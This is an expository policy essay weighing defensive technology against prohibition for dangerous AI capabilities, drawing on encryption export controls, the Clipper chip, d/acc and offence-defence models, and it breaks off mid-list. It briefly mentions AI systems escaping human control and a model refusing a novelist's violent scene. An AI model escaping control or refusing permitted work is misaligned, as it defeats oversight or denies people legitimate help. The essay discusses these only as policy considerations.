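# Defensive technology as a substitute for prohibition in managing dangerous AI capabilities

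## Restricting a capability or defending against it

A government that faces a dangerous new technical capability can try to control who has it, and can also support tools that make it less harmful once many people have it. Policy on weapons, encryption, biotechnology and artificial intelligence usually combines the two approaches, and people disagree about how far defensive tools can replace restrictions.

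AI models that find flaws in software are a simple example of the choice between restricting a capability and defending against it. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker with such a model could break into systems that previously only a specialist could break into. The people who run those systems could use the same model to find and repair the flaws. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Instead, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, it gave access to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could begin repairs before models of similar ability became widely available.

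### Restriction, defence and mixtures of the two

A prohibition, broadly defined, is any rule that keeps a capability from people, such as a ban, a licence requirement, an export control or a compulsory limit on release. Such rules often serve a strategy of nonproliferation, which means stopping a capability from spreading beyond a few trusted holders. A developer can also pursue nonproliferation without a prohibition, as Anthropic did when it chose to delay Mythos Preview.

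A defensive technology is a tool or system that reduces the harm a capability can do, whoever has that capability. For example, patching a flaw in a server protects it from any attacker who relies on that flaw, whether a teenager or a foreign intelligence service. Resilience is a society's broader capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm. It includes backup generators in hospitals and crews who have practised restarting a power grid.

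*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from an AI system through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Limits on what companies build or release act on the first two steps. Adaptation means accepting that the capability exists and has spread, and acting on the later steps. For example, suppose a criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails to a company's staff in order to get into its systems. The company can make staff names and contact details harder to find, install software that flags suspect messages, and keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief who gets in learns less.

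Laws can restrict a capability or defend against its misuse. A statute that forbids the public to have a model is a prohibition, whereas one that punishes computer fraud applies to use. Bernardi and colleagues count such penalties as adaptation. Preferring defence therefore doesn't mean preferring less government. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who favour resilience over nonproliferation for AI, admit in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that resilience requires more of the state in some ways. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while one executive order can restrict a handful of companies.

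Whether defence can work depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend in a given field at a given time. A tool that helps both sides can still help one more than the other. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unexpected inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, in part because software makers have deeper access to their own systems than intruders do. The essay also concedes that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, when fifteen-year-olds could knock large shopping sites offline. A balance that favours defence in software in one decade is weak evidence about the next decade, and even weaker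 evidence about pathogens or drones.

Few approaches rely purely on restriction or purely on defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, favours a mostly defensive approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It would speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power, ahead of those that favour attack. Delays like Glasswing's fall between restriction and defence. Their value depends on what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The buffer ends at the latest when someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and change its parameters, and nobody can recall the copies. Bernardi and colleagues similarly recommend staged release because it gives society time to adapt, which helps only if people use that time.

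On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies responded with a different mixture of restriction and defence. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret, and brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Secrecy alone would achieve little because, as they point out, laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. But it reduces the risk that a published method could do damage in the months before the replacement is finished.

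Restriction and defence were complements in that episode, because each made the other more useful. The claim that defence can *replace* prohibition is stronger. It means that once the defence is in place, restriction adds too little to justify its drawbacks. A good outcome from using both cannot establish this, because either one may have been responsible.

### Keys, key length and who can read a message

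Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits (0s and 1s), can read it. If the cipher has no hidden weakness, an attacker's best method is to try one key after another, which cryptographers call brute force. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, compare this to opening a safe whose lock gives no clue to its inner workings, so the burglar has to dial combinations until one works.

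Each added bit doubles the number of keys to search, because every existing key can be extended with either a 0 or a 1. A key of *n* bits therefore has 2ⁿ possible values, and a search finds the right one halfway through on average, after 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts. Ten extra bits multiply the work by 1,024.

The growth is hard to picture without a real machine. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a computer costing less than $250,000 to break a message encrypted with a 56-bit key. According to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, it tested 92 billion keys a second and succeeded in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. Simple division gives the average time that the same machine would need for other lengths:

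| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at 92 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ years |

The last figure is about four billion times the age of the universe. In the mid-1990s, US rules generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys, and 128-bit keys are ordinary now.

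Blaze and colleagues observed that encrypting with 128-bit keys typically takes little more computing than encrypting with 40-bit keys. Few other fields have an offence-defence balance like this, where a little extra work by the defender leaves the attacker with an impossible amount.

The arithmetic holds only if the attacker has to search for the key. Blaze and colleagues warned that cryptographers consider it rash to assume a cipher has no shortcuts. An attacker may also be able to avoid the search without finding a flaw in the cipher. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and also advises on protecting American ones, did this in a secret programme called Bullrun. One method, according to Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*, was to compromise the software that generates random numbers for encryption. If those numbers are predictable,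 a 128-bit key made from them offers far less than 128 bits of protection.

Ciphers like those in the table are symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. Two strangers need a safe channel to agree on a key, but they don't have one until they share a key. Public-key encryption solves this problem with a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Because these methods are slow, computers normally use them only to agree on a fresh symmetric key, which then encrypts the traffic. Key pairs also allow digital signatures, which the owner creates with the private key and anyone can check with the public key.

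The two keys in a pair are mathematically related, so security depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one. RSA, the first fully practical system, probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a problem mathematicians have studied for some 350 years, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recounts in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and uses shorter keys. Both can be attacked by methods faster than brute force, so they need much longer keys than symmetric ciphers do. A 3,072-bit RSA key, a 256-bit elliptic-curve key and a 128-bit symmetric key are usually considered about equally strong.

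That assessment may need revision. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) warned that AI companies' discoveries affected some cryptography in current use, but it did not identify which. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's accompanying list of algorithms to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, since the NSA's older guidance already preferred larger curves and long RSA keys. Both want a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which consists of newer public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The strength of public-key encryption has been well tested but not proved.

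HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages, combines these pieces. A website presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to it. The browser checks the signature of the certificate authority that issued it, then the signature on that authority's own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that came with the browser. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains each link in this chain. The browser and site then agree on a symmetric key and use it to encrypt the rest of the visit.

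This arrangement gives browser makers a good deal of power over everyone's defences. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on one common 256-bit curve. By Hurst's count, about a quarter of the web's unexpired certificates come from authorities with such keys. Most sites will change over at an ordinary renewal without anyone noticing.

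HTTPS protects a message only between the user and the website. A webmail company decrypts the messages it receives and can read them, as can an intruder on its servers or an official with a court order. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read the message, because the keys stay on their devices. The service carries data it cannot decrypt, so a legal order to the service will not produce the text.

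Key escrow is one way to restore the state's access to encrypted data. Someone keeps a copy of each decryption key, which the state can use under a legal order. The best-known attempt was the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. Escrow doesn't shorten the key, so brute force remains as hopeless as before, but a thief can now get the key by stealing the stored copy.

### Two cases that answer different questions

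Encryption has been both a defensive technology and a capability that a state tried to restrict. In the 1990s, US officials worried that criminals and foreign powers would send messages the government couldn't read, so they wanted either to limit strong encryption or to keep a way to decrypt messages. The case can therefore show whether a state can hold back a capability that consists of mathematics and software, for how long, and how much this harms people who want it for legitimate purposes.

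The history of encryption controls is much less informative about defence, because no defensive technology replaced the controls when they were loosened. Nothing made criminals' encrypted messages harmless while keeping everyone else's private. Governments instead accepted some loss of access and looked for other ways to read encrypted messages, including the Bullrun programme.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed mass surveillance on a scale that few outsiders had suspected. Law had not stopped the surveillance, and companies responded to the disclosures by encrypting more of the data they carried and stored. Encryption now served as a defense against a dangerous capability, surveillance. This case can show whether a tool can reduce the harm from a capability that its holders keep, how quickly such a tool spreads, and what it leaves exposed.

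The NSA case cannot show that prohibition would have failed. A legislature can cut the budget of its own intelligence agency or rewrite the agency's powers, but it has no such control over a model file that strangers have already copied. Law's failure to restrain the NSA before 2013 is therefore weak evidence about whether law can restrain a company about to release a model, or a hobbyist who has downloaded one.

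People who merge the two cases draw conclusions that neither supports. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, so the fact that it spread without disaster doesn't show that dangerous AI capabilities can too. An exploit for hospital software, for example, does nothing for the hospital until someone turns it into a repair. Nor does the fact that encryption made surveillance harder show that defenders with good tools will generally prevail. That success depended on each extra key bit doubling the attacker's work, as in the table above, and vaccines and drone jammers have no equivalent.

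Published accounts differ in how clearly they separate the cases. Brookings treats the Clipper chip, Bullrun and the FBI's later dispute with Apple over a locked iPhone as one long fight about government access. That framing suits its subject, since officials wanted readable messages throughout, but it is a poor basis for comparing restriction with defence, because encryption changes roles partway through. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates the cases more carefully. It uses the 1990s controls to illustrate the burdens of restriction and draws its evidence for resilience from other cases, mainly the response to early computer worms.

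Companies could turn to strong encryption after 2013 partly because the earlier attempt to restrict it had not lasted. A state that restricts a dual-use tool, whether a cipher or an AI model that finds vulnerabilities, may be taking away a defence that its citizens will need later. That potential loss counts against any prohibition, though how much depends on how well the defence would have worked.

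## Arguments and models: when defence could replace prohibition

Supporters of defence and supporters of restriction often share the worry that AI will let a small group do damage that once took the resources of a state. They disagree about whether defenders can prepare before that ability spreads, and about what happens if they don't.

### Speeding up defence on purpose

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle he called differential technological development. Societies may be unable to permanently stop a dangerous technology, but they can influence the order in which technologies arrive. They should therefore try to delay harmful ones and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biotechnology, for instance, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for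 as long as possible.

Buterin's d/acc comes from this idea, though at first he emphasised the protective half almost exclusively. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds partly to effective accelerationism, which favours faster technological progress in general, and partly to plans that trust a small group to use great power wisely. His case for defence is political as well as practical, because people who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful authority to protect them. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped a very decentralised state survive among stronger neighbours. Technology can have a similar effect, since a country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to take action against people for spreading a disease.

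Buterin lists four kinds of defence. Large-scale physical defence includes missile interceptors, but he considers resilient infrastructure more underrated, such as the satellite service that kept Ukraine online during the war. Biological defence includes air filtering, ultraviolet disinfection, monitoring of wastewater for pathogens, and vaccines that local facilities can produce. Cyber defence deals with attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. Its tools include browsers that isolate one program from another and secure chips in phones. Information defence deals with disputes where people don't agree who the attacker is, such as arguments over misinformation. For these he likes prediction markets and Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve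 the correction.

These defences differ in how much their makers need to know about the attack. An air filter reduces the spread of both seasonal flu and an engineered virus, so it is useful even if nobody foresaw the particular threat. Most vaccines have to match their pathogen, so someone must identify it first. Buterin concedes that some technologies are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. He also concedes that defence won't solve every problem, for example because nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear body armour.

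According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin in 2024, the essay inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive companies. Founders received 12 weeks of living expenses, and the incubator received an option to invest $250,000. This kind of funding suits defences that customers will buy. Many others are harder to sell, because a project that gives away its designs and avoids central control loses the usual ways of charging for them. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) therefore wants new ways to fund public goods.

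The objection that Buterin had found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that building all these defences might take decades, while dangerously powerful AI might be only a few years away. In the same essay, he responded by accepting two kinds of regulation.

Buterin prefers liability, under which people harmed by an AI system could sue its user, the company that offers it as a service, or its developer. He also suggests suing the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks during a catastrophic attack, which would give data centres and laboratories a financial reason to secure their machines in advance. But liability does little to restrain armies, and victims cannot recover much from an attacker who is anonymous or bankrupt.

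If liability isn't enough, he would support what he calls a soft pause. Governments would build the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, and would use it only at a critical moment. Each industrial-scale AI chip would contain a component that let the chip run only if it received signatures from three international bodies every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not quietly exempt one country's army. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware.

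A soft pause is a temporary prohibition that treats everyone alike, so the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration doesn't think that defence can always replace prohibition. He also doubts that either of his two measures would work for long, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### The case for keeping dangerous AI scarce

Others doubt that defences will ever catch up in the fields that matter most. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI often favours the attacker in biology and critical infrastructure. An engineered pathogen copies itself, while the search for a treatment is slow and may fail, as it has for many natural viruses.

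Their argument about infrastructure rests on patch lag, the delay between the release of a repair and its installation. Chrome updates often, so it recovers quickly when someone finds a flaw, but the software that runs a power grid or a water plant may stay unrepaired for years, sometimes decades. The operator may be unable to interrupt the service, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. A novice with a good enough AI model could search such systems automatically, and would need only one flaw that the defenders had missed.

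Hendrycks and colleagues don't want to restrict every dual-use technology. They would spread those that favour defence as widely as possible, and restrict those that favour offence and could cause a catastrophe. For AI of the dangerous kind they propose three barriers:

- Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check that the chips had stayed where the buyer said, and the chips themselves could detect that they had crossed a border and shut down.
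- Information security means protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or deliberate leaks. The aim is to stop terrorists and disaffected employees. Keeping out the most capable states might take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.
- AI security means safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests and help its developer to detect malicious users.

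The model for prohibition is the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with chips in place of enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison, arguing that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

Kapoor and Narayanan raise a more specific objection in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such bottleneck in AI, where the core methods are public and a rival state can match a leading model within months. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that chips are the bottleneck. That is a good answer when the goal is to train the most advanced model, but a weaker one when the goal is only to run a model that others have already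 trained and published.

On this view, nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to train models, that barrier fails for every potential target at once. Resilience consists of many separate defences, so one can fail without exposing the rest. This contrast is slightly overstated, because organisations that all run the same software can fail together. Still, relying on scarcity has a real drawback, because it leaves everyone behind the barrier unprepared for its failure.

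Kapoor and Narayanan also expect enforcement to grow more intrusive. As published models improve, a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. But escalation isn't inevitable, and in their own example of encryption controls, the government eventually gave way.

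### Frontier targets, fixed targets and the adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner replies to Hendrycks and colleagues and grants most of their premises. She agrees that AI is improving quickly at coding and scientific research, and that those abilities could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen. She also agrees that some people would try and that society has no reliable way to stop them. She rejects only the conclusion that the answer is to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading.

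She bases this on a distinction between two kinds of target. A frontier target is the most advanced AI at any given time. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a regulator concerned with the frontier can concentrate on the few organisations with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid. The cost of reproducing that ability falls after it first appears, as chips and training methods improve, so a regulator who wants to contain it must watch more people every year.

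Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can guide someone through making smallpox remains just as dangerous after better models appear. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land.

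Legislators have already faced a version of this difficulty. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. As Buterin points out, the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a state-of-the-art model for about $6 million.

Toner still sees a role for governments during the adaptation buffer, when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments and companies could use that time to help infrastructure operators rework their security, build the newest AI abilities into widely used defensive software, stockpile protective equipment, and plan for recovery. Many of these measures don't involve AI.

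Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays its end. They can also start it sooner by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological work.

Toner therefore differs less from her opponents than her title suggests. She supports limited delays, and one of her examples of adaptation, screening orders for synthetic DNA, keeps some materials from some customers. She objects to restrictions that have no planned end and no accompanying programme of repair. She also limits her claim to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. Even for misuse she offers no guarantee, because someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer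 in which to adapt.

### How much time a buffer gives, and what it is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. The following example is illustrative, and its figures are assumptions rather than measurements.

Suppose that building a model with some dangerous ability costs C₀ at first, and that the ability counts as widely available once the cost has dropped to C₁. If the cost falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *T* years it is C₀/rᵀ. Setting this equal to C₁ and solving for *T* gives the length of the buffer:

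T = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(r)

If costs fall tenfold each year, a thousandfold reduction, from $100 million to $100,000, takes three years. That time is quite sensitive to *r*. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and another company's offer two years later to match it for a tenth of the price. At that rate, about 3.2-fold a year, the same reduction would take six years.

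This assumes that each newcomer has to train a model. If a developer releases comparable weights openly, everyone else pays only to run them, and the buffer may last only months. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

The value of those months depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose every system is exposed at the start and defenders halve the exposed share every *h* months. After *T* months, the share still exposed is 2^(−T/h).

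| Time for defenders to halve exposure | Exposed after 6 months | After 12 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.0004% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 12.5% |

With a six-month buffer, the fast defenders protect seven in eight systems, while the slow defenders protect fewer than three in ten and would need three years to match the fast ones. So the value of a short delay depends on who is using it. A further six months reduces exposure by another 21 percentage points for the slow defenders but only 11 for the fast ones, who have few systems left to protect.

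Steady halving is an optimistic assumption, because the easy repairs come first and a utility whose software supplier no longer exists may never get one. If a tenth of systems can't be repaired, the exposed share can't fall below 10%, however long the buffer is. The remaining systems may also be the ones that matter most, but the table counts an unpatched water plant the same as an unpatched games console.

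### What happens when both sides improve

Better tools help attackers and defenders at once, and the net effect can reverse as the tools improve. The arithmetic above leaves this out, since it treats attackers as waiting for a capability to arrive. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens as both sides increase their investment. They start from a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D, and then raise A and D while holding their ratio constant.

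Their cyber model concerns zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds D, with neither number larger than N. Each of the attacker's finds has a D/N chance of being one that the defender has found too, which makes it useless. The expected number of zero-days left to the attacker is therefore

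A × (N − D)/N

If an attacker and a defender of equal skill each find 10 of a system's 100 vulnerabilities, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed, because the two lists hardly overlap. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

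They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. A small army can't guard a whole border, so an attacker can mass troops at a weak point. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to guard the whole border. Four conditions are enough to produce the pattern: fully covering a point protects it, the defender can invest enough to cover every point, smaller investments leave gaps, and the attacker fails overall if every point holds.

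Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose that the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, that each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its missile, and that every missile that gets past hits the target. Ten missiles produce one hit on average and a thousand produce a hundred, so hits increase even if the defender's spending keeps pace with the attacker's. To reverse this trend, the defender would need a solid wall of interceptors, but they would get in one another's way. Drones that can hover and coordinate might be able to form such a wall, though Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain.

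The cyber model suggests that AI could eventually find nearly every flaw in a piece of software before release, but it is less encouraging about the transition. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, so a company that writes bad code faster than it checks it may never reach the range that favours defenders. A flaw also stops being a zero-day once the defender knows about it, even if attackers can still exploit it. A water plant that is slow to install patches can be attacked through a flaw that its supplier fixed years ago. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is therefore compatible with Hendrycks and colleagues' pessimism, because defenders can have the advantage in finding flaws and still lose it through slow patching.

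If attackers and defenders use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender by leaving fewer zero-days than independent searching would. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and their results do not show that biology follows the same pattern.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues from history that new technology seldom shifts the balance between attack and defence. He observes that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the internet nor disappeared from it. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any visible rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war per head of population have varied enormously since 1400 but show almost no long-term trend. He suggests that most attackers also have to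 defend themselves, so a technology that makes attack or defence easier doesn't give anyone a lasting advantage. He thinks the burden of proof should fall on people who expect AI to be different.

The post *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* adds an economic reason for stability. The more damage a new weapon threatens, the more its potential victims will spend to neutralise it. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carrier.

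Tabarrok's evidence is good reason to distrust confident predictions of collapse, but it is weaker evidence that defence will keep up without deliberate effort. War deaths depend on politics, medicine and alliances as well as on weapons, so a flat trend can hide large changes in how easy it is to attack. An article from NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes the history of warfare as a constantly shifting balance between offence and defence. Cannon, for example, made many castles useless. The symmetry between attackers and defenders also does not apply to a lone terrorist, who has no territory to protect. The economic argument has a similar gap, because a navy owns its carriers and can defend them from its own budget, whereas no single buyer suffers all the harm from a pandemic.

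Past stability also reflects what people did to maintain it. Companies spent heavily on security while computing became cheaper, and we can't infer from the absence of disaster what would have happened without that spending. Forecasts that the balance between offence and defence will shift deserve equal caution. War on the Rocks notes that such forecasts have often failed.

### When one failure is too many

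Good average outcomes offer little reassurance if a single attack could be catastrophic. Bostrom developed this point in 2019 as the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

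Bostrom's main example asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use it, some would, and cities might become impossible to sustain. Better bunkers would not have solved the problem. His vulnerable world hypothesis states that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited means to prevent crimes and no effective way to solve global problems together, and some people are willing to cause mass destruction.

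Bostrom therefore considered much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In one of his scenarios, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that sends encrypted video and audio for machines to inspect. He also discussed the dangers of such a system, including its use by a tyrant. Buterin quotes the scenario as an extreme case of the centralised control that d/acc is meant to avoid, and objects that those in central control are often a source of risk themselves. Bostrom's and Buterin's worries are both reasonable. The hypothesis doesn't establish that a black ball exists, but a long record of successful adaptation doesn't rule one out, because a civilisation that had drawn one would not have survived to record it.

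Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply similar reasoning to defensive acceleration. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development. If governments leave AI largely unregulated and dangerous abilities spread, defence has to work in *every* field where an attack could be catastrophic, because excellent software security would not help against a pandemic. They consider this a very strong requirement, and expect some future technologies to be much easier to use as weapons than to defend against.

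Deterrence can't fill the gap. States refrain from nuclear attack partly because they fear retaliation, but a terrorist who intends to die has no such fear, so defenders must block each weapon. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration might avert some risks in practice. They object to relying on it alone, and this objection holds even for a reader who thinks a halt is unrealistic.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell consider when the benefits of restriction outweigh its drawbacks. They divide misuse into stages, much as Bernardi and colleagues do, and find that limiting access to a capability tends to block the most legitimate use. A model that refuses to write anything about violence can't help a novelist with a murder scene, but a social network can remove fake sexual images without affecting other uses of image generators. Anderljung and Hazell call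 this conflict between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use the misuse-use tradeoff, and prefer to act at the later stages where possible.

Anderljung and Hazell think that restricting a capability is most warranted if the potential harm is especially severe, if later measures would not work well enough by themselves, and if the restriction can be narrow. These conditions don't all have to apply. A very blunt restriction could still be justified if the harm were great enough, and a very narrow one might be worthwhile even if the harm were moderate. They expect the case for some restrictions to strengthen as AI improves, though more precise ways of limiting access would reduce the downsides of restrictions.

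### Six conditions for replacing a prohibition

The disagreement turns on facts that differ from one capability to another. Defence has its best claim to replace a prohibition where six conditions hold:

1. The restriction leaks. If a rule can keep a capability from dangerous people for a long time and at a tolerable cost, there is little reason to give it up. Toner's argument applies to capabilities that keep getting cheaper.

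2. A few actors can deploy the defence by default. A browser maker can protect millions of people with one update, and most of them won't notice. Thousands of water utilities, each with its own old equipment and small staff, are more like the slow defenders in the table.

3. The defence blocks a whole class of attack. Cleaner air hinders many airborne diseases, including unknown ones. A patch closes one flaw and leaves the attacker free to look for the next.

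4. Someone has a reason to pay. The reason might be profit, fear of a lawsuit, or a government contract. A defence whose benefits go mostly to strangers will need public money or a legal duty.

5. The law permits it. Rules against a dangerous tool can also forbid its protective uses, as controls on encryption do. Defenders may also need legal permission to test systems, share information about attacks or disable a hostile device.

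6. A single failure is survivable. Every defence fails sometimes. A bank can refund a stolen payment and improve its software, but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen. Where one successful attack could kill millions, a defence that meets the other five conditions may still be a reason to add protection rather than to lift the restriction.

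## The US attempt to restrict encryption, 1991 to 2000

Strong ciphers escaped American control early in the 1990s, but the US controls on encryption had much more effect on what was built into ordinary telephones and software. The officials behind the policy worried more about these products than about a determined person finding a strong cipher. The controls are still the usual example of a restriction that failed to contain a technology. In the popular account, they were bound to fail because a cipher is only mathematics and nobody can ban mathematics.

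### How an export rule weakened encryption at home

American law never forbade people in the United States to use encryption. When academics began to publish serious work on ciphers in the 1970s, the government sought legal control over such research. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, recount that a committee of educators proposed only that authors could volunteer their papers to the NSA for comment. Officials then turned to export rules, which could reach products even if ideas were out of reach. (Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key encryption and campaigned against the controls.)

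The United States had two systems for licensing exports. The State Department licensed munitions and relied on the NSA's advice about ciphers. The Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter of munitions needed a separate licence for each product and had to name the customer, which was awkward for anyone who sold software through resellers. Approval could take weeks or months. Unlike the Commerce rules, the munitions law did not require officials to consider whether foreign companies would supply the same thing anyway.

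The US classed encryption as a munition because hardly anyone outside government used it in the years after the Second World War. Once businesses needed it, officials tried to separate military from civilian ciphers by strength. This works badly because a cipher strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the company RSA Data Security agreed on a quick approval route for products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer could then break a 40-bit message in about a month, so keys of that length were too weak to protect a company's product plans. The NSA also had reason to dislike the arrangement, because interception equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, and encryption interferes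 with that selection. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the sorting would have become very difficult. The agency therefore had an interest in how many people used encryption as well as in how strong the encryption was.

A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that argues against any return to export controls on encryption, reports that large companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate foreign versions of their products with weaker encryption or none. Many other companies sold only the weak version, even at home, because two versions cost more to develop and had to work with each other, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the worse one. Few American customers wanted strong security enough to justify the extra expense.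 The export rules therefore weakened the encryption in products sold to Americans, and some software kept accepting export-grade keys for so long that researchers were still finding ways to exploit them in 2015.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that connected to a telephone's handset and encrypted calls with DES, the 56-bit cipher that had been a federal standard since 1977. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government feared the device would interfere with its wiretaps, and that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to switch to it, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the alternative, a chip called Clipper. Companies would be free to export products containing it.

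Clipper used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA, with an 80-bit key. A panel of outside experts reviewed Skipjack and found no shortcut for breaking it. They estimated that the cost of breaking it by brute force would take 36 years to fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES. This matches the key length, because Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than DES's, and the cost of computing would halve 24 times in 36 years if it halved every 18 months.

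The key escrow worked in six steps:

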